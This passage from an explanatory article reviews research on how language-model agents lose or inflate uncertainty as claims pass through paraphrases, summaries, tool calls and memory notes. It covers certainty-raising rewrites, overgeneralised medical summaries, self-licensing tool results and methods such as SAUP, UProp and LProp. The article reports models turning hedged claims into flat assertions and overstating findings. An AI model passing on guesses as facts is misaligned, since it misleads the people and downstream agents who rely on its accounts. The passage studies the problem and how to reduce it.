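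Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Gemini, for example, paraphrased one paper's claim that the happiness response to having a child "may be strongest" the first time, and changed the phrase to "is strongest". But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the science sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it in the X-ray sentences.

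The tendency to raise certainty was strongest in the most tentative sentences. It could do the most harm there, because an agent's guess is also tentative if worded honestly. In the quarter of science sentences that sounded least certain, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of cases. In the most certain quarter, the models lowered it in 20% to 50% of cases. Some of this is unavoidable, because a very tentative sentence has little room to become more tentative. But the two groups were the same size, so a model with no preference should have produced roughly equal numbers of rises and falls.

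Many of the changes were slight. When the team counted only pairs that the judge rated "clearly" different, the distortion rate in the news rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A different automatic scorer, trained on human ratings, also gave lower rates but mostly showed the same tendency.

Some of the hedges may not have expressed real doubt. A model paraphrased an X-ray report's statement that the heart "appears top normal in size" as "The heart is a normal size." The judge scored this as a large rise in certainty, but radiologists may write "appears" out of habit, and the judge can't distinguish a habitual hedge from a real one.

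Belem and colleagues suggest that models distort science more than X-ray findings because their training data included similar scientific claims, and they fall back on familiar wording. The study's instructions to the models may also explain part of the gap. The instructions for science paraphrases said to avoid copying phrases from the source, which practically forces a model to replace "may". Those for X-ray paraphrases had no such rule, and those for simplification said to preserve all clinical information. An agent that is free to reuse the source's words might therefore distort science less than the models in the study did.

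The team also tested whole documents, which are closer to what agents pass to one another. When models paraphrased or summarised 500 scientific abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims they kept, and they raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In 800 sets of X-ray findings, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences. In these tests the judge first had to match each claim with its counterpart in the rewritten text, and the team hasn't yet checked this method against human ratings.

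### Several rewrites in a row

To imitate a chain, the team had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. The share of sentences that had become less certain hardly changed for any model.

Suppose that each rewrite had an independent 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty, and that no later rewrite undid a rise. After five rewrites, the share of sentences with raised certainty would be

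1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The first rewrite made 20% of the sentences more certain. The next four did the same to only about a quarter of the remaining 80%, or roughly 7% per rewrite, bringing the total to 40%. The chances of a sentence becoming more certain are therefore not independent from one rewrite to the next.

One likely reason is that sentences differ in how much certainty they can gain. If only the half of the sentences chosen for their hedges could become more certain, and each had a 40% chance per rewrite, the total would be 20% after one rewrite and 46% after five, which is much closer to the observed result. But this explanation can't be quite right, because models raised the certainty of only 25% to 30% of the least certain X-ray sentences at the first rewrite. A model may also change less when it rewrites its own output, which already uses words it tends to choose. Reversals can't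 explain much of the gap, since sentences that had become more certain rarely changed back.

Nearly all the change in the science sentences came at the first rewrite. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per hundred words, so the models may have had more to gradually remove. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

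Multiplying a one-step error rate by the number of steps will therefore overestimate the damage, at least for chains like these. For science texts, shortening a pipeline from five rewrites to two would prevent very little of the damage, whereas passing on the original sentence would prevent all of it. But each of these chains used a single model. In a pipeline that mixes models, each new model might change the wording in its own way, and the changes might not level off so soon.

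### Earlier telephone games

Earlier studies of such chains measured other things. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a text fifty times in a row. They tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long it became. With looser instructions, texts that started out very different tended to end up more alike.

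In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to a hundred times. One news story sent through Thai was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. By the hundredth round, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock. Chains through French lost facts much more slowly. With two models in one chain, the French results were slightly worse than either model's alone, and the Thai results fell between the two. Tighter instructions reduced the distortion.

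*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of experiments that use language models to simulate human societies, tests how much the instruction matters. It repeats an earlier study in which 15 agents were told to pass a message along a chain "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from the original significantly faster. When the researchers instead told the agents to be "as inaccurate as possible", the drift did not differ significantly from the drift with no instruction about accuracy.

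The comparison between agents' default behavior and their behavior when trying to be inaccurate had a p-value of 0.079, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The result doesn't show that agents are equally careless in both cases. The study also measured overall similarity of meaning, which a missing "may" hardly affects. In Belem and colleagues' chains, similarity stayed high while certainty rose. A developer who monitors a pipeline only for similarity could miss confidence laundering.

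### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can also mislead by broadening a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: from a statement about particular patients to one about a whole category, from past to present tense, and from a finding to a recommendation.

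One article, for instance, found that certain weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary changed the claim itself, so this isn't confidence laundering in the strict sense. Many of the broader claims still had a "may" or a "suggests". But a doctor who read only the summary would be more confident that the drug is safe than the trial justifies.

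Six of the ten models drew broad conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek were the worst, overgeneralising in 26% to 73% of cases depending on the instructions. The Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst at preserving certainty in news rewrites. A model that preserves a claim's scope may therefore not preserve its certainty, although the two studies tested different versions of Claude.

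Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with medical experts who had summarised the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts were a demanding standard because they write for other doctors and have less reason to exaggerate than a university press office does.

Part of the difficulty may be that models interpret broad statements differently from the people who write them. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and models interpret such statements, and warns that chatbots may summarise findings in ways the scientists would find too broad.

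### Instructions and settings

Summaries got worse when Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies. The odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The researchers wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this.

Belem and colleagues had somewhat more success with the science sentences. They added three instructions one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites.

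Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the models' net tendency to raise it. This is a little like the experiment by Graeber and colleagues, in which people passed on a forecast's reliability much better when the recording screen reminded them to mention it. But the models still raised certainty in 19.4% of paraphrases, down from 26.7%, and now lowered it about as often. The instruction therefore helps someone who wants averages over many texts, but not a repair agent deciding whether to act on a single diagnosis.

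The two studies found different effects of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At temperature 0, a model nearly always picks the most likely word. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased certainty distortion in every model, mostly through more frequent rises in certainty. Perhaps a plain verb is usually the most likely next word, and some randomness makes a hedge more likely. A developer who lowers the temperature to keep summaries from overgeneralising may therefore make them sound more certain.

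### Larger models

Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models from three of the families. The table shows rises and falls separately, again as percentages of all rewrites.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | X-ray paraphrase: raised | X-ray paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
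| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger Claude models raised certainty in under a third of their news rewrites, compared with about half for smaller ones. Size made no difference for Gemini. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in news twice as often as it raised it, but with X-ray sentences it raised certainty almost six times as often as it lowered it. A test on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat another.

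All eight models are older than the strongest models of late 2026. The newer ones may well preserve hedges better, but this table shows no clear trend to base that prediction on.

### Possible causes

Shortening is only part of the reason that rewrites raise certainty. Models may drop hedges to save words, since a sentence still makes sense without them, and Belem and colleagues confirmed that shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty. But when they looked only at news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of them. When software compresses an agent's memory, a hedge's survival seems to depend more on how explicit it is than on its length, according to *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026).

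Genre also affects the wording. When asked to write like journalists, Claude and Gemini used phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' own "We find". But when the team applied the same test to real news stories about the same findings, the certainty had changed in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. The comparison is rough because the journalists had different instructions and perhaps more information. Genre also can't explain the changes in the plain paraphrases, since the models weren't asked to change the style.

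The researchers asked the models what they believed about each scientific claim, and found almost no relation between those beliefs and the changes in certainty. This rules out fairly well another explanation, that models strengthen claims they agree with and weaken claims they doubt.

The most popular explanation is how the models are trained. Developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict those choices, and train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this teaches models to sound sure, because the people comparing answers penalise admissions of uncertainty.

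Some evidence supports this. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) finds that models trained in this way use more words that strengthen a claim than words that weaken it, while earlier versions of the models do the reverse. The reward model in that study gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with a strengthening word only 0.82. The human preferences were also biased against hedges but not in favour of emphatic language. The training therefore seems to reward plain, unhedged statements, which is what a model produces when it replaces "may" with "is". *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model it tests gives higher scores to answers with a high stated confidence.

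These studies are about models answering questions, however, whereas a model that rewrites a text only has to preserve someone else's judgment of how sure to be. Belem and colleagues accept that such studies don't establish the cause of what they found. They also found that Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences and that GPT-5.4 did the same in news, which the explanation doesn't predict. A better test would have one model rewrite the same sentences before and after preference training.

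*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, leads them to depart from a text they should follow without saying so. One departure it lists is weakening a claim, as when a finding the source calls "confirmed" becomes something the source "claims". If this training is the cause, it may make models overstate or understate certainty, depending on the text.

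Training can also be part of the remedy. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for training models so that the wording of their answers matches their confidence. In one step, a model removes any hedges from a sentence and adds new ones to match a given confidence level. A rewriting agent could do something similar if the sender supplied a confidence level with the claim.

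### What a model's own hedges are worth

Belem and colleagues used only sentences written by people. In a pipeline, the hedge usually comes from another model, and it's less clear how much information that hedge carries.

Models don't avoid hedging in general. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by models with 150 by people and found that empty gestures of hesitancy were twice as frequent in the models' essays. His instructions had asked the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may account for some of these gestures. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that heavy use of AI moves people's essays from taking a side towards neutrality. A neutral essay can still state its claims flatly, but the result is evidence against the idea that models make everything more forceful.

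Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model's hedges match its own confidence. They had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets and hedge when unsure. To estimate how confident a model was in a statement, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the statement. They then averaged these estimates for each hedge, so "probably", for instance, might correspond to 80% confidence in a given model.

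Within one dataset, these averages predicted the confidence behind new statements fairly well, with a typical error of 11 percentage points for GPT-5. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to 26 points. A receiving agent therefore can't reliably use the average for GPT-5's "probably" in medical questions to interpret the word in a report about a server.

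Different hedges also stood for similar levels of confidence, and their order changed from one dataset to another. For most models, much of the apparent consistency in the rankings came from statements with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

For many models, whether they hedge appears to be a more dependable signal than which hedge they choose. The receiver may lose very little when a summarising agent changes another model's "may" to "probably", but it loses the most useful part of the signal when the agent changes "may" to "is".

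## Tool calls and handoffs that omit doubt

An agent can mistake another agent's guess for a fact even if neither of them rewords it. Many handoffs have no place for a hedge. A search engine takes a query, a database field takes a value, and a command either runs or doesn't. If the sender never put its doubt into words, telling the next agent to preserve hedges won't help, because it receives none.

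### How a near-tie disappears

A model can rate several search queries about equally or strongly favor one. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has three possible queries.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm choice | 95% | 3% | 2% | Query 1 |
| Near-tie | 36% | 34% | 30% | Query 1 |

If the software always sends the most probable query, the search engine receives the same text in both cases, with no indication of how close the choice was. Entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread, is about 0.33 bits for the firm choice and 1.58 bits for the near-tie, almost the maximum for three options.

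In symbols, let π be the agent's probabilities and Φ(π) the output that the software picks from them. Here π₁ and π₂ differ, but Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂). Any later estimate of risk, g, that uses only the output must therefore be the same in both cases:

g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂))

The receiver can still learn how risky such queries are on average, but it can't tell which ones were near-ties. Similarly, if the summarising agent always writes "caused by", a reader can't tell how sure the log-reading agent was.

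This argument depends on the receiver having only the output. An agent that also sees the user's question may notice that the query fits it badly, and one that can rerun the sender can learn even more. If the software picked queries at random according to their probabilities, 64% of reruns in the near-tie would send something other than Query 1, compared with 5% for the firm choice.

A near-tie isn't always a reason for doubt, because the three queries might be different wordings of the same search, and then it hardly matters which one the agent sends. Conversely, a model that has misread the logs may assign 95% probability to a useless query. The probabilities measure how strongly the model favors a query, which is only a rough guide to how good the evidence for it is.

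The loss does most harm when the alternatives lead to different conclusions. In another invented example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Even if the next agent copies this perfectly, it has no reason to ask about Howard.

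### When the tool is another language model

Romanchuk and Bondar are concerned with what happens when an answer comes back from a tool. Their argument has three premises about the software that runs an agent:

1. It treats what agents write and what tools return as the same kind of statement.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It gives each statement a status, such as one that allows the system to assert it outright, and statements written by language models can influence that status.

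A tool can itself be a language model. In Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code, an agent calls a "risk expert" tool to assess a task, and the tool sends the question to a second model. The software records that model's opinion as a tool result, just as it would record a sensor reading, and the agent bases its recommendation on it.

The reasoning becomes circular when the agent asks the tool, which is a second model, about the agent's own claim. If the second model agrees, the software records its agreement as an observation, which raises the status of the claim even though neither model has looked at anything new. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "self-licensing" and argue that it is inevitable under the three premises.

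"Inevitable" is too strong, because software could satisfy all three premises and use only databases and sensors as tools. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that the second premise causes trouble only when some tools are language models. They also argue in their proof that because both models produce the same type of statement, the same process produced both statements, which doesn't follow. Two witnesses both give testimony, but the second can still corroborate the first if she saw the event herself.

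The premises do support the weaker but still worrying conclusion that software of this kind can't tell corroboration from repetition of the same claim, because it records both as observations.

### The comparison with Gettier

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier challenged the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. A stopped clock is a standard illustration of the problem. Someone glances at a clock that stopped at two, and it happens to be two. Her belief is true, and trusting a clock is normally reasonable, but most people would say she doesn't know the time, because the clock would have shown two whatever the time was.

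Romanchuk and Bondar see the same gap in agent software. A model-based tool may guess the right diagnosis, and the system can cite the tool's result as justification, but nothing connects that result to the patient's actual condition. They add that Gettier cases depend on a coincidence, whereas the software creates this gap every time it records a guess as an observation.

The comparison isn't exact, because Gettier cases involve true beliefs and a laundered claim is often false. Trusting a clock is also a good policy that happens to fail, whereas treating every tool result as an observation is a bad policy.

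### Observers, computations and generators

Romanchuk and Bondar's remedy is for the software to record what kind of tool each result came from.

| Class | What the tool does | Examples | Can its result count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reports the state of the world | Sensor, database query | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms existing observations by fixed rules | Sorting, filtering | Yes |
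| Generator | Produces new statements | Any language model | No |

The sample code is stricter than this table. It gives strong status only to confirmed results from observers, so even a correctly sorted list of sensor readings would count as weak. That may be an oversight in a short sketch.

A bigger difficulty is that one tool can return different kinds of content. In the outage example, the repair agent might find "Cause: configuration change" by querying a database. The query is classed as an observer, but the entry is a language model's guess. A web search can establish that a claim appears on a page, but not that the claim is true. Romanchuk and Bondar insist that a claim's status should depend on its content and not on the channel it came through, yet they attach the class to the tool. Under their principle, the software would need to attach the class to each claim and keep it there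 when an agent stores the claim.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also finds, in experiments, that web search makes agents significantly more overconfident, while tools that run code make them less so. It attributes the difference to search results being noisy and running code giving definite feedback. The study used the two kinds of tool in different domains, so the tasks may account for some of the contrast. This division differs from Romanchuk and Bondar's, since a web search is closer to an observer than to a generator. Excluding generators would therefore not prevent this overconfidence.

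### Whether better models can help

Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that better models can't solve the problem. "Even an ideal LLM remains a GENERATOR", they write, so a stronger model behind the "risk expert" tool would still return an opinion that the software wrongly treats as an observation. They make the same objection to using one model to judge another's work.

They are right about the software's mistake. If it records a guess as an observation, the record omits the chance of error, whether that chance is 35% or 10%. A better model lowers the chance of error, but the record still omits it.

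But a better model can change how much confidence a claim warrants. Suppose the log-reading agent's diagnoses are right 70% of the time, and a second model reviews them. The company has tested the reviewer on this agent's diagnoses of old outages with known causes.

| Reviewer | Approves correct diagnoses | Approves wrong diagnoses | Chance that an approved diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 70% |
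| Fairly good | 90% | 30% | 87.5% |
| Very good | 95% | 5% | 98% |

The reviewer doesn't need new evidence to achieve this. It may simply read the same logs more carefully, or make different mistakes.

The reviewer's approval can count as evidence, though Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that it is neither a new observation nor the result of a verified rule. Doctors treat a blood test's result as evidence, even though it can be wrong, because trials have measured how often it is wrong, and the tests on old outages measure the same thing for the reviewer. But its approval may add very little if both agents run on the same model.

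The second model might also have separate evidence. Suppose it opened the database logs, which the log-reading agent had skipped, and reported that the database was healthy. Its report is a language model's output, so the sample code would always rate it as weak, even though it is based on a new observation. In systems where a subagent returns only a final message, that rule would downgrade almost everything the main agent learns from its subagents. Judging the report by the log entries behind it would be better, provided the software keeps a link to them.

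The claim that better models can't help depends heavily on the premise that software treats all tool results alike. Romanchuk and Bondar don't consider their premises logically necessary, and they say that labelling model-based tools and excluding their results from the observations prevents the failure. They describe the premises as the dominant pattern in agent software and point to several well-known frameworks, but their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often deployed systems fit this pattern.

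The way software files a result also doesn't settle what the agent will believe, as Kwon's test with the staff directory showed.

### Estimating doubt over several steps

An agent's doubt has to be estimated before software can pass it on. The agent's confidence in its final step isn't enough for that estimate, because an agent can make a poor choice early and then reason confidently from it.

*SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user whose security camera filmed a neighbour entering her garage without permission. She asks an agent whether she can use the footage in court. The agent searches for surveillance law, finds a general definition and concludes that she can, overlooking privacy law and the rules on what evidence courts admit.

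SAUP, their method, calculates an uncertainty U for each step from the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote. It multiplies each by a weight W and combines all N steps:

U(agent) = √[((W₁U₁)² + … + (WₙUₙ)²) / N]

Squaring gives very doubtful steps more influence. If three steps have uncertainties of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and each has a weight of 1, the result is 0.41. The ordinary average is 0.30, and the last step alone gives 0.10. The weights depend on how far the agent has strayed from the question and how well the tool results match what it was trying to do. In the main version, the software learns the weights from hand-labelled runs, which are slow and expensive to produce.

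Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the chance that a method assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. SAUP scored 0.783 with Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated reasoning steps. The formula scored 0.629 with equal weights, and the best method that judged only a single step scored 0.610.

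The learned weights don't always improve the score. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources, SAUP scored 0.778 with GPT-4o, while the same formula with equal weights scored 0.782.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, instead separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits. If Y is the current decision and E stands for all the earlier ones, then

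H(Y) = H(Y given E) + I(Y; E)

H is entropy, and I is mutual information. Suppose each of the three near-tied queries leads the agent firmly to a different cause of the outage. Within any one run, the diagnosis looks certain, so the first term on the right is zero. Across many runs, the diagnosis has the same entropy as the query, 1.58 bits, all of it inherited. An agent that receives the result of only one run cannot see this uncertainty.

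UProp estimates the inherited part by repeating the task. By default it runs the whole task ten times and samples ten decisions at each step, or about 500 decisions for a five-step task. Across five models, its average AUROC on Linux operating system tasks was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best method that estimated each step separately. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.628 and 0.593, so even UProp was not much better than guessing.

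In the Linux tasks, leaving out inherited uncertainty lowered UProp's score by 4 to 7 points, depending on the model. Inherited uncertainty also made up most of the total uncertainty after the first few steps. This is a reason for agents later in a pipeline to account for earlier choices that they were not shown.

SAUP and UProp both estimate uncertainty, but neither passes the estimate to the next agent. An estimate written to a log that no agent reads doesn't inform the next agent.

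### Ways to send doubt along

The sender can express its doubt in words, as a single score, or as a list of alternatives. It can also send part of its internal state, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The table shows what each might look like in the outage example.

| Form | What the repair agent might receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Possibly the configuration change; database logs not checked" | A later agent may reword it |
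| Score | "Configuration change: 0.45" | Doesn't show what else is possible or what to check |
| Alternatives | "Configuration change 45%, database fault 40%, other 15%" | Doesn't explain the doubt, and may omit the true cause |
| Internal state | A few hundred numbers | People can't read it, and other models usually can't use it |

Scores are the easiest of these to store, and perhaps also to misread. Xia and colleagues point out that a signal's meaning can change between components even when the number stays the same. For example, a search tool might report 0.8 because the passages it found cover most of the question, and the next agent might read this as an 80% chance that the answer is right. To track such changes, their framework records what a signal is about, whose uncertainty it expresses, who uses it and for what.

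To choose which cases a person should review, a score only has to rank them by risk. But a rule such as "act without asking if confidence is above 0.9" needs 0.9 to mean the same thing every time. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a fixed threshold is safe.

A score also doesn't show what to do about the doubt. If the user's request was ambiguous, the agent should ask; if the search found too little, it should search again; and if two sources disagree, it should check them. Shi and colleagues argue that a handoff should therefore include the kind of risk as well as the amount, which can be done in words. A model's "probably" can stand for different levels of confidence in different subjects, but a specific note such as "database logs not checked" avoids that problem.

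### A test with a small model

Shi and colleagues tested how well different handoffs preserve a sender's doubt. As the sender, they used a very small model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, because a stronger one might be sure of most of its answers. For each question from HotpotQA, the sender wrote a search query, read the web results and answered.

They ran each question 20 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers were spread over many groups, they labelled the question high-uncertainty. They then tested whether a separate predictor could recover this label from what the sender had handed over.

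| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. When the team broke down 600 questions by difficulty, between 77% and 82% of each group counted as high-uncertainty. If the test had a similar mix, a predictor that always answered "uncertain" would be right about 79% of the time, which matches the result with words and beats the results with a score or with the answer alone. This comparison is approximate because the team may have set the threshold differently in the test.

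AUROC is a better guide here because always giving the same answer gets only 0.5. Adding a score raised AUROC about a fifth as much as internal state did, and adding words raised it about two thirds as much.

A more basic limitation is that the labels show only whether the model's answers vary, so a model that makes the same mistake 20 times counts as certain. The predictor also only had to detect doubt, while an agent has the harder task of deciding what to do about it. Shi and colleagues do report that every receiving model they tried was less overconfident when it got an uncertainty signal.

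### LProp

In November 2026 the same group published *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method that addresses both limitations. The paper evaluates uncertainty estimates by whether the answers are wrong, and its receiver can change the answer it inherits.

The sender first reads some private evidence and draws up a list of candidate answers. For each candidate it hands over three things: the answer, its probability, and 64 numbers that summarise the model's internal state for that answer. The receiver never sees the private evidence, but it gets new evidence of its own. A small trained network then revises the probabilities, while the language model itself stays unchanged. For each candidate,

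new probability ∝ [(1 − α) × inherited probability + α × probability from the new evidence] × e^ρ

The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily to rely on the probabilities the model derives from the new evidence alone. The parameter ρ raises or lowers each candidate according to its internal-state numbers and the new evidence. For yes-or-no questions, α is 0, so the whole revision comes from ρ.

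In one recorded multiple-choice statistics question, the sender gave option D a probability of 91.6% and option B, the correct answer, 5.1%. After the receiver read a second solution, B rose to 76.9%, and after a review of that solution it reached 87.3%. If the sender had passed on only "D", the receiver would not have known that B was a candidate. But the team chose this case after seeing the results. The sender was also confident and wrong, so an honest report of its confidence would have conveyed very little doubt.

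The main experiments used two models with seven to eight billion parameters and four sets of questions. BoolQ, for instance, has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The sender read the first third of the passage, and the receiver got the rest in two parts. The team compared LProp with four other methods, including SAUP, UProp and AUQ. AUQ has the model keep written notes on its confidence and reconsider its answer when it is unsure. The table compares LProp with the best of the four in each column. The answer score is the percentage correct, except on HotpotQA, where partly correct answers earn partial credit.

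| Questions | Model | Answer score: LProp | Answer score: best other | AUROC: LProp | AUROC: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Qwen3-8B | 83.1 | 78.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | Mistral-7B | 80.1 | 71.9 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| StrategyQA | Qwen3-8B | 72.5 | 67.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| StrategyQA | Mistral-7B | 65.0 | 59.2 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| MMLU mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 89.5 | 89.2 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
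| MMLU mathematics | Mistral-7B | 58.9 | 46.8 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 52.5 | 51.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA | Mistral-7B | 40.2 | 29.0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

LProp led in every row, but its lead in mathematics answers with Qwen3-8B was only one question out of 314. It also had an advantage in training, because the team trained its network for each row on between 512 and 4,096 questions with known answers, but trained the other methods only where they required it. SAUP and UProp weren't designed to revise answers, so the team gave them one extra round of reflection. Some of LProp's lead probably comes from these differences and not from the internal state it passes on.

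A second experiment is more informative because the team changed what the receiver got and kept the questions and evidence the same. Before any new evidence arrived, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 1,548 of 2,306 questions across the four sets. The table combines the results from all four.

| What the sender handed over | Right answers at the end | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and internal state (full LProp) | 1,751 | 203 |
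| A short written summary of the private evidence | 1,716 | 168 |
| Probabilities only, with a different receiving network | 1,676 | 128 |
| Probabilities only, with LProp's own network | 1,625 | 77 |

The written summary, of at most 128 tokens, achieved 83% of the full method's gain. It might do even better with retraining, because the paper doesn't list the text version among those retrained for their own kind of handoff. The summary described what the sender had read, not how unsure it was. A receiver with some of the evidence may be able to judge for itself how much to doubt the answer.

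The two bottom rows show how much the result depends on the receiver. Neither network had the sender's internal state, but one gained 51 more right answers than the other. When the team replaced the internal state with random noise, the receiver got fewer answers right than the sender had at the start. This shows that LProp's network uses the internal state, though a network designed to work without it can still do fairly well.

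### Cost, readability and closed models

LProp's clearest advantage is that it processes less text. With Qwen3-8B on BoolQ, it used an average of 578 tokens per question, compared with 4,733 for AUQ and 4,489 for UProp. Across all eight settings it used 61% fewer tokens than AUQ on average and 71% fewer than UProp. These figures exclude training and don't measure running time or memory use. Most of the reduction comes from not repeating the task or reconsidering the answer in writing, so a pipeline that passed on one short summary might also use few tokens. Token use grows if every agent in a long pipeline adds its own summary and keeps all the earlier ones.

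Many developers couldn't use LProp because it needs access to the model's internal state, which interfaces that return only text or word probabilities don't provide. The numbers also have no fixed meaning outside the model that produced them, and in the experiments the sender and receiver were always the same model. A company that uses a cheap model to read logs and a stronger one to choose the repair would need a way to translate between them, which LProp doesn't offer.

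LProp also can't choose an answer that isn't among the sender's candidates. On HotpotQA, the candidates came from four sampled answers, plus an "other" category that the receiver couldn't choose as its final answer. The full method corrected only 21 of the 267 initially wrong answers. In the outage example, if the log-reading agent had never considered a database fault, new evidence of one could make the repair agent less sure of the other causes but couldn't lead it to the right one.

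Internal state also doesn't help an engineer who wants to know why a repair failed. Shi and colleagues accept this in their earlier paper and recommend adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the handoff. A short summary alone came close to LProp's results, so text seems the sensible default for a pipeline that combines different companies' models. The log-reading agent could list the most likely causes with rough probabilities and name the logs it hadn't opened. None of these experiments tested a handoff that included both.

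## Memory notes and what the next agent believes

Text is a sensible default for passing doubt between agents, but memory consolidation rewrites that text, and the agent that later reads the note sees only the new version. Whether a guess ends up being treated as fact then depends on what the consolidation software writes and how the later agent reacts to it.

### How a conversation becomes a stored fact

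Mem0 is a memory product that developers add to their own agents. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe its original design, which has two phases:

1. The software gives a language model the latest user message and reply, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation. The model lists the facts that seem worth keeping.
2. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar memories already in the store. The model then adds the new fact, uses it to extend an old one, deletes an old one that it contradicts, or does nothing.

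To find similar memories, the software converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. It converts a later request the same way and gives the agent the closest matches. This search hardly distinguishes a hedged claim from a flat one. Kwon found that "probably an admin" scored 0.91 for similarity to the flat claim, on a scale where 1 means identical, while a confident paraphrase scored 0.90.

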